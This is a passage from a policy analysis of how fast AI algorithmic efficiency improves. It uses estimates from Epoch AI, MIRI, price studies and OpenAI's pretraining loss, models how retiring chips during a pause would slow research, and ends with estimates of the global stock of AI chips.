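Lines like these often pass through only a handful of models, so one unusual release can change the slope greatly. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. A line through just these two models would show fivefold progress in a month, or about 240-million-fold in a year.

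Anson Ho, who also worked on the 2024 and 2025 estimates, reviewed all this evidence in Epoch AI's February 2026 essay. Ho's best guess is a g of about 10 once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and warns that the guess could change from day to day. The evidence on post-training is the weakest because companies publish little about how much computation it takes. Individual post-training techniques have improved models as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation would, and the first reasoning models gained roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests, but neither figure gives a steady yearly rate.

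### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to reach an existing capability. Frontier progress is the improvement in methods that lets developers surpass the best existing model without more computation. MIRI measured catch-up progress. Ho and colleagues came closer to measuring frontier progress, because they followed the most capable models and left out distilled ones, which learn from stronger models' output.

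Distillation is a large part of why catching up is so much faster. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training computation. Researchers usually count only the smaller model's training, so the comparison shows a gain of more than thirtyfold, even though the teacher had to be trained first.

Other developers can also catch up by using better data. They now filter web text carefully, pay experts to write examples, and use existing models to generate practice problems. Unlike distillation, this can also improve the most capable models. It is less clear how general the gains are, because developers often choose data that resemble the tests researchers use to compare models. If models improve more on tests than at other work, all the benchmark-based estimates are somewhat too high. Ho suspects this effect is modest but can't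 quantify it.

Developers also differ in how good their methods are, but some estimates, including Ho's earlier work, assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth could be as much as nine times slower than Ho had estimated. In 2025, Whitfill and two co-authors estimated g at 3, with an interval from 2 to 40.

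### What falling prices measure

Prices for AI are easier to find than figures for training computation. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They found that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

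This fall in price has several causes, so it doesn't measure g. Cheaper hardware accounts for some of it. If the computation a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year, dividing that out leaves a 10-fold fall a year. That still includes the effects of better software for running models, smaller models distilled from large ones, and changes in profit margins. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium when a capability is new and lose it as competitors arrive. Prices for a given score initially fall at a rate of 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

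*The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tried to remove some of these influences. It looked only at models that anyone can download and run, to control for competition, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining gain was about threefold a year. This figure is cleaner, but it still measures the cost of running models rather than training them.

The estimate also depends on which prices are used. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked posted prices for 3,208 models, rather than only the cheapest way to reach each score. After adjusting for quality, prices roughly halved each year. The cost of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models write many more tokens. Removing benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it moved the estimated price trend by a factor of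 1.6 a year. Contaminated benchmarks can therefore considerably distort an estimated rate of progress even when they rank models correctly.

Price data are most useful for judging how many copies of existing models people could run, and much less useful for judging how much computation someone would need to train a new one.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

The newest evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, and proposed that developers use this measure, called log-perplexity or loss, to agree on shared safety limits. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions. *OpenAI publishes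 Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that produced groundbreaking mathematics.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The record covers 13 models, tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

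Over a limited range, each tenfold increase in effective training compute (the computation in a run multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) lowers the loss by roughly the same amount. If the loss falls seven times as fast, the new yearly growth factor for effective compute is therefore the old one raised to the seventh power, so it would be a mistake to multiply g by seven. The new factor also includes any growth in the size of training runs, which has to be divided out to leave g. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year.

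The calculation also depends on how much OpenAI's loss falls for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Raschka notes that a plot of loss against training FLOP is still missing, so the table uses three assumed values.

| Assumed fall in loss per tenfold increase | Yearly growth of effective training compute before February 2026 | Yearly growth since | g since, if training runs grew fivefold a year |
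|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 1,300 | 260 |
| 0.10 | 1.7 | 36 | 7 |
| 0.15 | 1.4 | 11 | 2 |

So the same seven-times-faster fall is compatible with a g of either 2 or 260. The middle row happens to agree with the other estimates, but that's no reason to trust it more than the other rows.

The earlier period is also odd, because every value in the second column is below 3. If OpenAI's pretraining runs had grown fivefold a year, effective compute would have grown at least that fast, so OpenAI probably did not scale up pretraining much in those years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning.

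This supports a less dramatic explanation for the sudden fall. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. If so, the new slope reflects a backlog and won't last, and fivefold is too low an estimate of how much the runs grew. If they grew 20-fold in that year, the middle row would give a g of only 1.8. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 over about three and a half years averages 0.043 a year. On the middle assumption, that means effective training compute grew 2.7-fold a year, including any growth in the size of the runs.

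Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Kaplan stressed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov estimated how much this matters by comparing 19 downloadable reasoning models. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability still rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of downloadable models. Because pretraining loss misses about half of the improvement, it can't provide g on its own.

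The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the test set is small. Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR hypothesis that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so an improvement in loss would not necessarily show up equally in test scores.

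Other evidence does suggest that progress is faster now than when researchers settled on g = 3. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability had grown about twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Growth in computation may account for part of this speedup, but better methods probably account for some of it too.

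### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that most of these numbers exaggerate how quickly people invent better algorithms. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 amount to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer and the discovery of how best to configure it. He attributes a factor of two or three to designs that use only some of a model's parameters for each token, less than 1.5 to five smaller changes combined, and about two to everything else.

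On this view, the eight-month halving time comes mostly from scaling up. The transformer's advantage over earlier designs grows with the size of the training run, so as runs get larger, a statistical analysis can show progress every year even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at 2.23-fold a year for large runs, based on experiments that allow for this effect.

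Byrnes attributes much of the remaining improvement to better data and to tuning software for particular chips. Such tuning can only help so much, because software can't use more than 100% of a chip's speed or store a number in less than one bit. Byrnes accepts the threefold yearly gain in *The Price of Progress* but thinks it mostly reflects distillation from better and better large models.

As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, a roughly 600-fold saving over seven years. Byrnes splits the saving into rough factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning, and 8 from data. Excluding hardware, the gain is about 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. This is only one small model, and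 Byrnes did not check the breakdown in detail, but the result makes a g of 2 believable even when data and tuning count fully toward it.

The retirement rate doesn't depend on whether a gain is strictly algorithmic, because A also counts better data. The objection matters more for predicting whether the gains will continue. If some of them depend on ever larger training runs, those gains should shrink when runs stop growing.

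Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses an invented example to show how this can affect the tenfold yearly gains rumoured at AI companies. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. But if the company used its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, the old methods might need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson thinks the real correction is small because companies probably measure progress every few months, and runs don't grow much in that time.

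### Which estimate suits which pause

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pretraining compute for a fixed level of text prediction | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute, following the most capable models and excluding distilled ones | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Training compute for a level somebody has already reached | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted average) | 2 to 200, around an overall expectation of 20 |
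| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | All training compute, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running downloadable models, without hardware gains | 3 | not given here |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost of reaching a benchmark score | 13 | 4.7 to 75, slowing with age |
| Byrnes | Learning algorithms alone, apart from the transformer | 1.3 | not given here |

If a pause is meant to stop more people from acquiring a capability that a few companies already have, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, the relevant figure is the rate of catch-up progress. Suppose a model with that capability took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which would keep about 160,000 H100s busy for 90 days at 40% of peak speed. If the compute required fell 20-fold a year, 400 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time after two years. If it fell 60-fold a year, 45 would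 be enough.

Shrinking the world's stock of chips is a poor defence against that, because a group that had kept 400 chips could still train the model even if governments met their retirement target. Catch-up estimates are more useful for deciding how small a cluster inspectors need to be able to find and how carefully companies need to protect their models from copying.

A rate of 60 would probably not last through a long pause. MIRI measured it while companies kept releasing stronger models for others to learn from. During a pause the best model would stay the same, so others would gain less and less by copying it. The price data suggest a similar slowdown, since the cost of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after somebody first reaches it.

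If the pause is meant to prevent anyone from building a model more capable than any that exists, frontier progress is the better guide. A developer would have no stronger model to copy and would need a very large amount of effective compute, so the total number of chips matters much more. Chip retirement is better at addressing this danger than others, so the retirement rate should follow the frontier estimates.

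### Low, central and high values

The low value, g = 2, is close to what nanochat implies and matches the bottom of Ho's 80% interval. It would be about right if Byrnes is correct about most of the gains and if recent acceleration comes more from computation than from methods.

The central value is g = 6, the main result of Ho and colleagues. It is the only estimate here that both follows the most capable models and excludes distilled ones. The estimate of 3 uses data that end before reasoning models appeared, and Ho's guess of 10 draws partly on evidence about catching up. Fully accounting for post-training and the possible acceleration in 2026 would raise the 6, but tuning for benchmarks and growth in the size of training runs may have inflated it. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say which is larger.

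The high value is g = 20, which matches both the estimate from the Llama 3.1 models and MIRI's overall expectation for catch-up. Frontier progress could be that fast if the recent improvement in pretraining continues and post-training adds to it. Higher values are possible, but the evidence for them comes mainly from catch-up estimates and the least favourable assumption about OpenAI's loss.

| | g | Removed per year | Removed per month | Left of 20 million H100-equivalents after 1 year | After 3 years |
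|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 50% | 5.6% | 10 million | 2.5 million |
| Central | 6 | 83% | 13.9% | 3.3 million | 93,000 |
| High | 20 | 95% | 22.1% | 1 million | 2,500 |

These values assume that laboratories keep their usual staff and computing power, so a pause that reduced either would lower them. If governments plan for algorithmic progress of 6x a year and the true rate is 20x, effective compute more than triples every year despite the retirements. If the true rate is 2x, effective compute falls by two-thirds a year, and governments destroy far more chips than they need to.

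## Estimating how much a pause slows algorithmic progress

All the estimates of g come from years when developers' computing power grew every year. A pause that closes the factories ends that growth, and retiring chips reverses it. Algorithmic progress should then slow for two reasons. Some methods help more in larger training runs, so part of the measured gain came from the growth of the runs. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and they would have fewer.

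Nobody has measured either effect well, but both matter a lot over a long schedule. At the central value of g = 6, about 2,600 H100-equivalents would remain in the world after five years under the simple formula. Allowing for slower research raises that to between 100,000 and three million.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on scale-dependent gains, or efficiency gains that grow with the size of the training run. The researchers trained small transformers with and without certain innovations and compared how much computation each version needed to predict text equally well. Most innovations helped very little. A popular new activation function, the formula each unit of the network applies to its input, gave a gain of 1.17 times, and different schedules for adjusting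 the learning rate gave less than 5%. The gains also overlapped. Reversing four innovations at once reduced efficiency by a factor of 1.33, whereas multiplying their separately measured effects gives 3.43.

They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models, across a range of sizes. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so its advantage grew about fourfold with 30 times more computation. By extending this trend to much larger runs and adding published estimates for other innovations, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.23-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 89% of that gain came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, mainly the transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its amount of training data.

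A developer who only trained the same transformer with a growing budget would seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM. For a pause, the right baseline is the transformers already in use on the first day, and the developer would show no improvement over those.

Gains that don't depend on scale amounted to only a factor of 2.6 over 11 years, or 9% a year (the 6,930-fold total divided by the 2,700-fold scale-dependent part). Epoch AI's older estimate of the total for the same years is about 3.2 times larger. If all of that difference came from gains that don't depend on scale, they would be 21% a year. Governments could offset progress of 9% to 21% a year by retiring between 8% and 17% of the chips each year.

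Relying on those figures would be reckless, though, because they leave out post-training, include little of the gain from better data, and hold only if nobody makes another advance as large as the transformer. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also objects that the experiments are too small. The LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the conclusions apply to runs of 10²³ FLOP, so the trend has to hold over more than five orders of magnitude. The relationship between gains and scale could change over that range. Ho adds that AI capabilities improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than larger runs do.

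The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, comes closer to a test of research on frozen hardware. Contestants race to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of text prediction on eight H100s. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the earlier paper, Gundlach compares the results with OpenAI's original GPT-2 from 2019. Efficiency at this size rose about 1.6-fold a year with the same data, and about 2.2-fold a year with better data included. These rates are close to the low value of g = 2. They are probably too high for larger models, because some of the winning tricks probably work only on small ones. But they also leave out any gains from later stages of training, since the contest covers only pretraining.

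### Research on a few chips

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing power researchers needed to develop the methods in use today. It lists 36 pretraining innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computation used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

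About half of the 36 techniques could still have been developed under a cap equal to the total FLOP used to train GPT-2, and about half under a cap of eight H100s per research group. Nine took a negligible number of operations to develop, because they are faster ways to do the same arithmetic and researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some of the nine still need many chips at once. For example, developing ZeRO, which spreads a training run over many chips, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

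Even the transformer took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could perform in 28 hours. After three years of retirement at g = 6, the simple formula would leave 93,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than 11,000 groups with eight chips each.

However, the FLOP used for innovations that took significant computation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued to 2028, the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the same 93,000 chips would support only 93 groups of that size.

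These figures have errors in both directions. Barnett counts only published experiments, so failed attempts and many later tests on larger models are missing. But researchers with few chips would waste less compute, by running smaller experiments and stopping the unpromising ones earlier. The catalogue also gives every innovation equal weight, so half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the gain.

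The largest algorithmic gains probably need more chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) separates innovations that help at any scale from those that help mostly at large scale. Three of the first kind, tested together on a small model, gave a 3.5-fold gain. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an essay based on the same work, attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to innovations that work best at large scale.

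This is compatible with Barnett's findings, because Sanderson and colleagues classify an innovation by the scale at which it helps, and researchers may well discover it on a much smaller machine, as they did with the transformer. Without large experiments, researchers lose the ability to tell which ideas will work at scale. Ho quotes an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good in small tests but fail in large ones.

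Tom Davidson thinks this problem is manageable because researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and because progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Governments retiring chips on a schedule could take that many away from most researchers, but probably not from all of them.

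If researchers spend the pause collecting untested ideas, someone who breaks it with a large cluster could test them quickly. A new method might also give a bigger gain in that illegal run than in the small experiments that governments used to estimate A.

### When compute stops growing

Economists have a standard way to describe research that gets harder as it advances. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply it to AI. If X is the computing power used for experiments, then

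dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

The exponent λ determines how much running more experiments helps, and β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If X grows at a steady rate for long enough, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of X. Sustaining a steady rate of algorithmic progress therefore requires computing power to keep growing, and a constant stock of chips isn't enough, however large it is.

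Whitfill and colleagues use this to forecast AI agents' time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that agents can complete half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon, or cuts it by about 45% if the number of researchers keeps growing as before. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, agents would reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% reliability on such tasks seven years later than the trend suggests.

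The paper checks its model against two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had trained several sizes with the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, as the paper's model predicts. This supports the link between compute and capability, but it provides little evidence about whether experiments drive algorithmic progress, which the paper assumes. The paper also assumes that labour never limits research, which rules out AI systems speeding up their own development without more chips.

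A freeze is a more extreme case than a slowdown. If X and the number of researchers both stay constant and g is the rate at the start, the equation gives

A = (1 + β ln(g) t)^(1/β)

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that puts λ/β at about 0.95. If λ is 1, β is also about 1, and methods that start out improving at g = 6 become only ten times as efficient in five years, compared with 7,776 times if g stayed at 6. But Ho points out that estimates of this kind assume threefold progress a year, and that faster progress would make λ/β several times higher. If λ/β is 3, with λ still at 1, β is a third and the five-year gain is 63-fold. A freeze could therefore greatly slow research and still let effective compute grow 10- to 63-fold in five years.

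### A model in which retirement slows research

Retirement should slow research further, because it also takes away chips that researchers already have. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes several earlier forecasting models that treat software progress as a product of experiment compute and automated research. The project's own working estimate, based on interviews and surveys, is that ten times more experiment compute yields about 2.5 times the research effort.

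If research effort is proportional to experiment compute raised to some power a, then 10^a = 2.5 and a is about 0.4. Suppose that experiments always get the same share of the world's chips and that methods improve in proportion to research effort. The growth rate of A is then

ln(g) × (C/C₀)^a

With half the chips, this rate falls to 76% of its original level. With a tenth of the chips, it falls to 40%, so a g of 6 becomes about 2.

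To hold A × C constant, the base has to shrink at the same proportional rate as methods improve. Writing c for C/C₀,

dc/dt = −ln(g) × c^(1+a)

Dividing both sides by c^(1+a) and integrating from c = 1 at the start gives

c^(−a) = 1 + a ln(g) t

and therefore

C/C₀ = (1 + a ln(g) t)^(−1/a)

For g = 3, a = 0.4 and five years, the bracket equals 3.2, and 3.2 raised to the power −2.5 is 0.055. So 5.5% of the base can remain, compared with 0.4% in the simple formula. As a approaches zero, the new formula approaches the simple one.

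| g | Left after 1 year, simple formula | With slower research | Left after 3 years, simple formula | With slower research | Left after 5 years, simple formula | With slower research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 54% | 12.5% | 22% | 3.1% | 11% |
| 3 | 33% | 40% | 3.7% | 12% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 17% | 26% | 0.5% | 5.7% | 0.01% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 5% | 14% | 0.01% | 2.2% | 0.00003% | 0.8% |

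At g = 6, governments would still have to retire 74% of the chip base in the first year, compared with 83% under the simple formula. The difference grows in later years because each round of retirement reduces the share of chips that must be retired in the next. In the fifth year, they would retire about 35% of the remaining chips, while the simple formula would still require 83%.

### Where the model is weak

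The exponent is the biggest problem, because the AI Futures Project's figure is for a laboratory with somewhat more or less computing power than now, and the table applies it to a world that has lost 98% of its chips. The available data do little to settle its value. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fits two models to data from four leading AI laboratories between 2014 and 2024. In one, researchers can easily make up for missing compute with more labour, which would mean a low value of a. In the other, research requires experiments close to the size of frontier runs and labour can't replace compute, so losing chips would slow research much more. At g = 6, an exponent of 0.2 would leave 0.6% of the base after five years, and an exponent of 0.8 would leave 7.2%.

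Researchers could also give experiments a larger share of the chips that remain. The five main AI developers used as much as half of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. If they all divided their computing power roughly as OpenAI did, experiments took up perhaps a sixth of the world total. A ban on large training runs would free more chips for experiments, and customers might lose access to chips before researchers did.

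In the worst case, experiments would displace every other use of compute, and experiment compute would not fall until five-sixths of the base had been retired. At g = 6, that takes exactly a year. In this case, only 0.6% of the base could remain after five years, rather than 2.2%. Governments could prevent this by retiring research clusters first, if they could identify them.

Leaving out β biases the model in the opposite direction. When ideas get harder to find, the growth rate of A is also multiplied by A^(−β). Since A equals C₀/C on this schedule, a + β replaces a in the formula. After five years at g = 6, 6.3% of the base could remain if β is 1/3, and 16% if β is 1.

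### Research by AI systems

AI systems that do research could cancel much of this slowdown. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which better methods produce more capable models, which help find better methods. They estimate that progress would keep accelerating without extra chips or people if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the current effect is 9%, though it has been rising. In a METR note of the same title, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call these numbers a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

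An enforced ban on training stronger models would break this loop, because better methods would no longer produce more capable models. The loop could continue only through small legal models and further training of existing ones. But researchers could still make better use of existing models, which are already useful. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of about two and four times, but warns that such reports are hard to interpret.

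Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in research, and experiment compute about one-third. With those weights, doubling labour productivity would make up for losing three-quarters of the chips. If labour can't replace large experiments, doubling its productivity would help much less.

Automated research doesn't necessarily take many chips. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reported that two AI agents had run about 10,000 experiments in two weeks, using about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. That is equivalent to about 42 chips running continuously, a group small enough that it would be easy to overlook. The agents narrowly beat the human record, cutting it from 2,990 training steps to 2,930, in a version of the speedrun contest that allows changes mainly to the optimiser, the procedure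 that adjusts a model's parameters.

The agents themselves also need chips. If the compute needed to run a model falls as fast as the compute needed to train one, a schedule that holds effective compute constant would leave the number of AI researchers roughly unchanged while the chips available for their experiments disappeared. Experiments would then be the bottleneck, and coordination could be another. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of virtual researchers may be held back by how well they can divide their work and combine the results.

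### Ideas already found but unused

Progress can also continue for a while without new discoveries. METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026) examined 77 successive records in the speedrun, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. That is a 31-fold speedup on the same eight chips, or about 6.5-fold a year. Methods taken directly from existing papers and software contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted methods a factor of 3.0, and methods invented during the contest a factor of only 1.6.

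Leading laboratories probably have a smaller backlog, because they already use much of the published research. But they keep their own methods secret, so each could gain from learning the others'. If researchers changed employers or published more during a pause, A could rise quickly for a year or two and then more slowly. OpenAI's sudden improvement in pretraining in 2026 may have come partly from such a backlog.

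Inventions made at small scale can also work for large models. Contestants developed the Muon optimiser early in the speedrun, and it was later used to train two frontier-scale Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

### What legal limits on research would add

Retiring chips has little effect on research that needs only eight of them, and almost none on work such as cleaning up data. Legal limits on research could apply to both, and could take effect before governments had retired any chips. Barnett concludes that caps on computing power probably need legal frameworks alongside them, and Sanderson and colleagues argue that hardware controls can't prevent all progress.

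In the model, a legal limit that halves research effort also halves the growth rate of A. If g was 6, it falls to the square root of 6, or about 2.4, and the simple retirement rate falls from 83% a year to 59%. This assumes that governments could enforce the limit.

The table compares these possibilities at g = 6, with 20 million H100-equivalents at the start. Every row except the first assumes that research slows as chips are retired, with a = 0.4.

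| Assumption | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | H100-equivalents after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research never slows | 17% | 0.01% | 2,600 |
| Research slows as chips disappear | 26% | 2.2% | 440,000 |
| Experiments first take over chips from all other uses | 17% | 0.6% | 110,000 |
| AI systems double the speed of research throughout | 11% | 0.5% | 100,000 |
| Ideas get harder to find (β = 1/3) | 32% | 6.3% | 1.3 million |
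| Ideas get harder to find quickly (β = 1) | 41% | 16% | 3.1 million |
| Legal limits halve research effort | 47% | 7.7% | 1.5 million |

The highest figure is about four times the lowest after one year and more than a thousand times the lowest after five, so governments could not sensibly fix a five-year schedule in advance. In the first year, they would do best to retire close to the full 83% of chips, since researchers would still have a backlog of ideas and could take over chips from other uses. Governments could retire a smaller share in later years if measurements showed that progress had slowed.

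## Counting the chips and forecasting how many are lost without an order

By the end of 2026, chipmakers will have sold about 52 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power, most of it less than a year old. If the factories closed and chips lasted five years, only about 15% of it would be lost in the first three years. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year (g = 3), effective compute would still be 23 times as high by then.

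### The size of the base

No published total covers late 2026, so the 52 million is a projection. It multiplies the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 by 2.6, the one-year growth in computing capacity that Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. "Capacity" could mean the whole installed base or the amount makers add each quarter, and people often confuse the two. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that global capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but Epoch AI got that figure by fitting a trend to quarterly sales.

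The sales data suggest that 2.6 is right for the installed base. Epoch AI estimates that the base tripled in 2025, so makers sold about 13 million of its 20 million H100-equivalents that year. If sales grew another 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with the trend since 2024, they would add about 33 million and bring the total to 53 million, 2.7 times the figure a year earlier. When growth is steady, the base and quarterly sales grow at the same rate, because recent sales make up most of the base.

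Shipments of Google's chips provide another check, and they also grew 2.5-fold in a year. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies the chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, up from 0.8 million in the same quarter of 2025.

The projection could still be off by several million. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected capacity to grow two- to threefold a year, which would put the total between 40 and 60 million. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth is slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Some of the chips sold are not running yet. About 42 million H100-equivalents would be running at the end of 2026 if installation takes three months, as in Epoch AI's reference scenario, or about 31 million if it takes six.

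The retirement schedules above start from 20 million H100-equivalents. Their percentages also apply to a pause that begins at the end of 2026, but the chip counts would be 2.6 times as large. At g = 6, three years of retirement under the simple formula would leave about 240,000 H100-equivalents rather than 93,000.

### Chip types and power

The table groups Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates by type of chip. The estimates total 18.1 million H100-equivalents because they cover only part of the last quarter of 2025. The last column divides each group's rated power by its computing power.

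| Chips | Share of computing power | Rated watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | 35% | 500 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 24% | 700 |
| Older or weakened Nvidia chips (A100, A800, H800, H20) | 4% | 1,640 |
| Google TPUs | 17% | 620 |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 10% | 740 (Trainium2 only) |
| AMD Instinct | 6% | 610 |
| Huawei Ascend | 4% | 980 |

Blackwell's share has probably grown since then, because Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by July 2026.

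Together, these chips have a rated draw (roughly the most power they can use continuously) of about 12 gigawatts. Epoch AI says that a data centre needs about twice as much once servers, networking and cooling are included, or about 24 gigawatts here. If the chips sold in 2026 draw as much power per H100-equivalent as Blackwell chips do, the total by the end of 2026 will be about 29 gigawatts for the chips alone, or nearly 60 with the other equipment. This includes chips still waiting to be installed.

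### How Epoch AI makes the estimates

Most chipmakers don't publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number, often from revenue. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the AI computing revenue the company reports each quarter among chip models, using executives' comments to investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. For the third quarter of 2025, it attributes about $23.3 billion to the B300. At $43,000 each, that comes to 541,000 chips, or 1.37 million H100-equivalents. If the true price were 10% lower, the count would be 11% higher.

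Nvidia's shipment figures allow a partial check of Epoch AI's model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell estimate is 460,000 chips below Nvidia's figure, a gap of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or 6% of the January total.

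The evidence for other makers is weaker. Epoch AI estimates the number of Google chips from Broadcom's revenue and a model of what each chip costs to make, and it relies on outside analysts for Huawei's. It is least confident about Amazon's, for which it combines a company statement with evidence from large data centres and analysts. But Amazon's chips make up only about a tenth of the total, so a 50% error in their number would change the total by about 5%.

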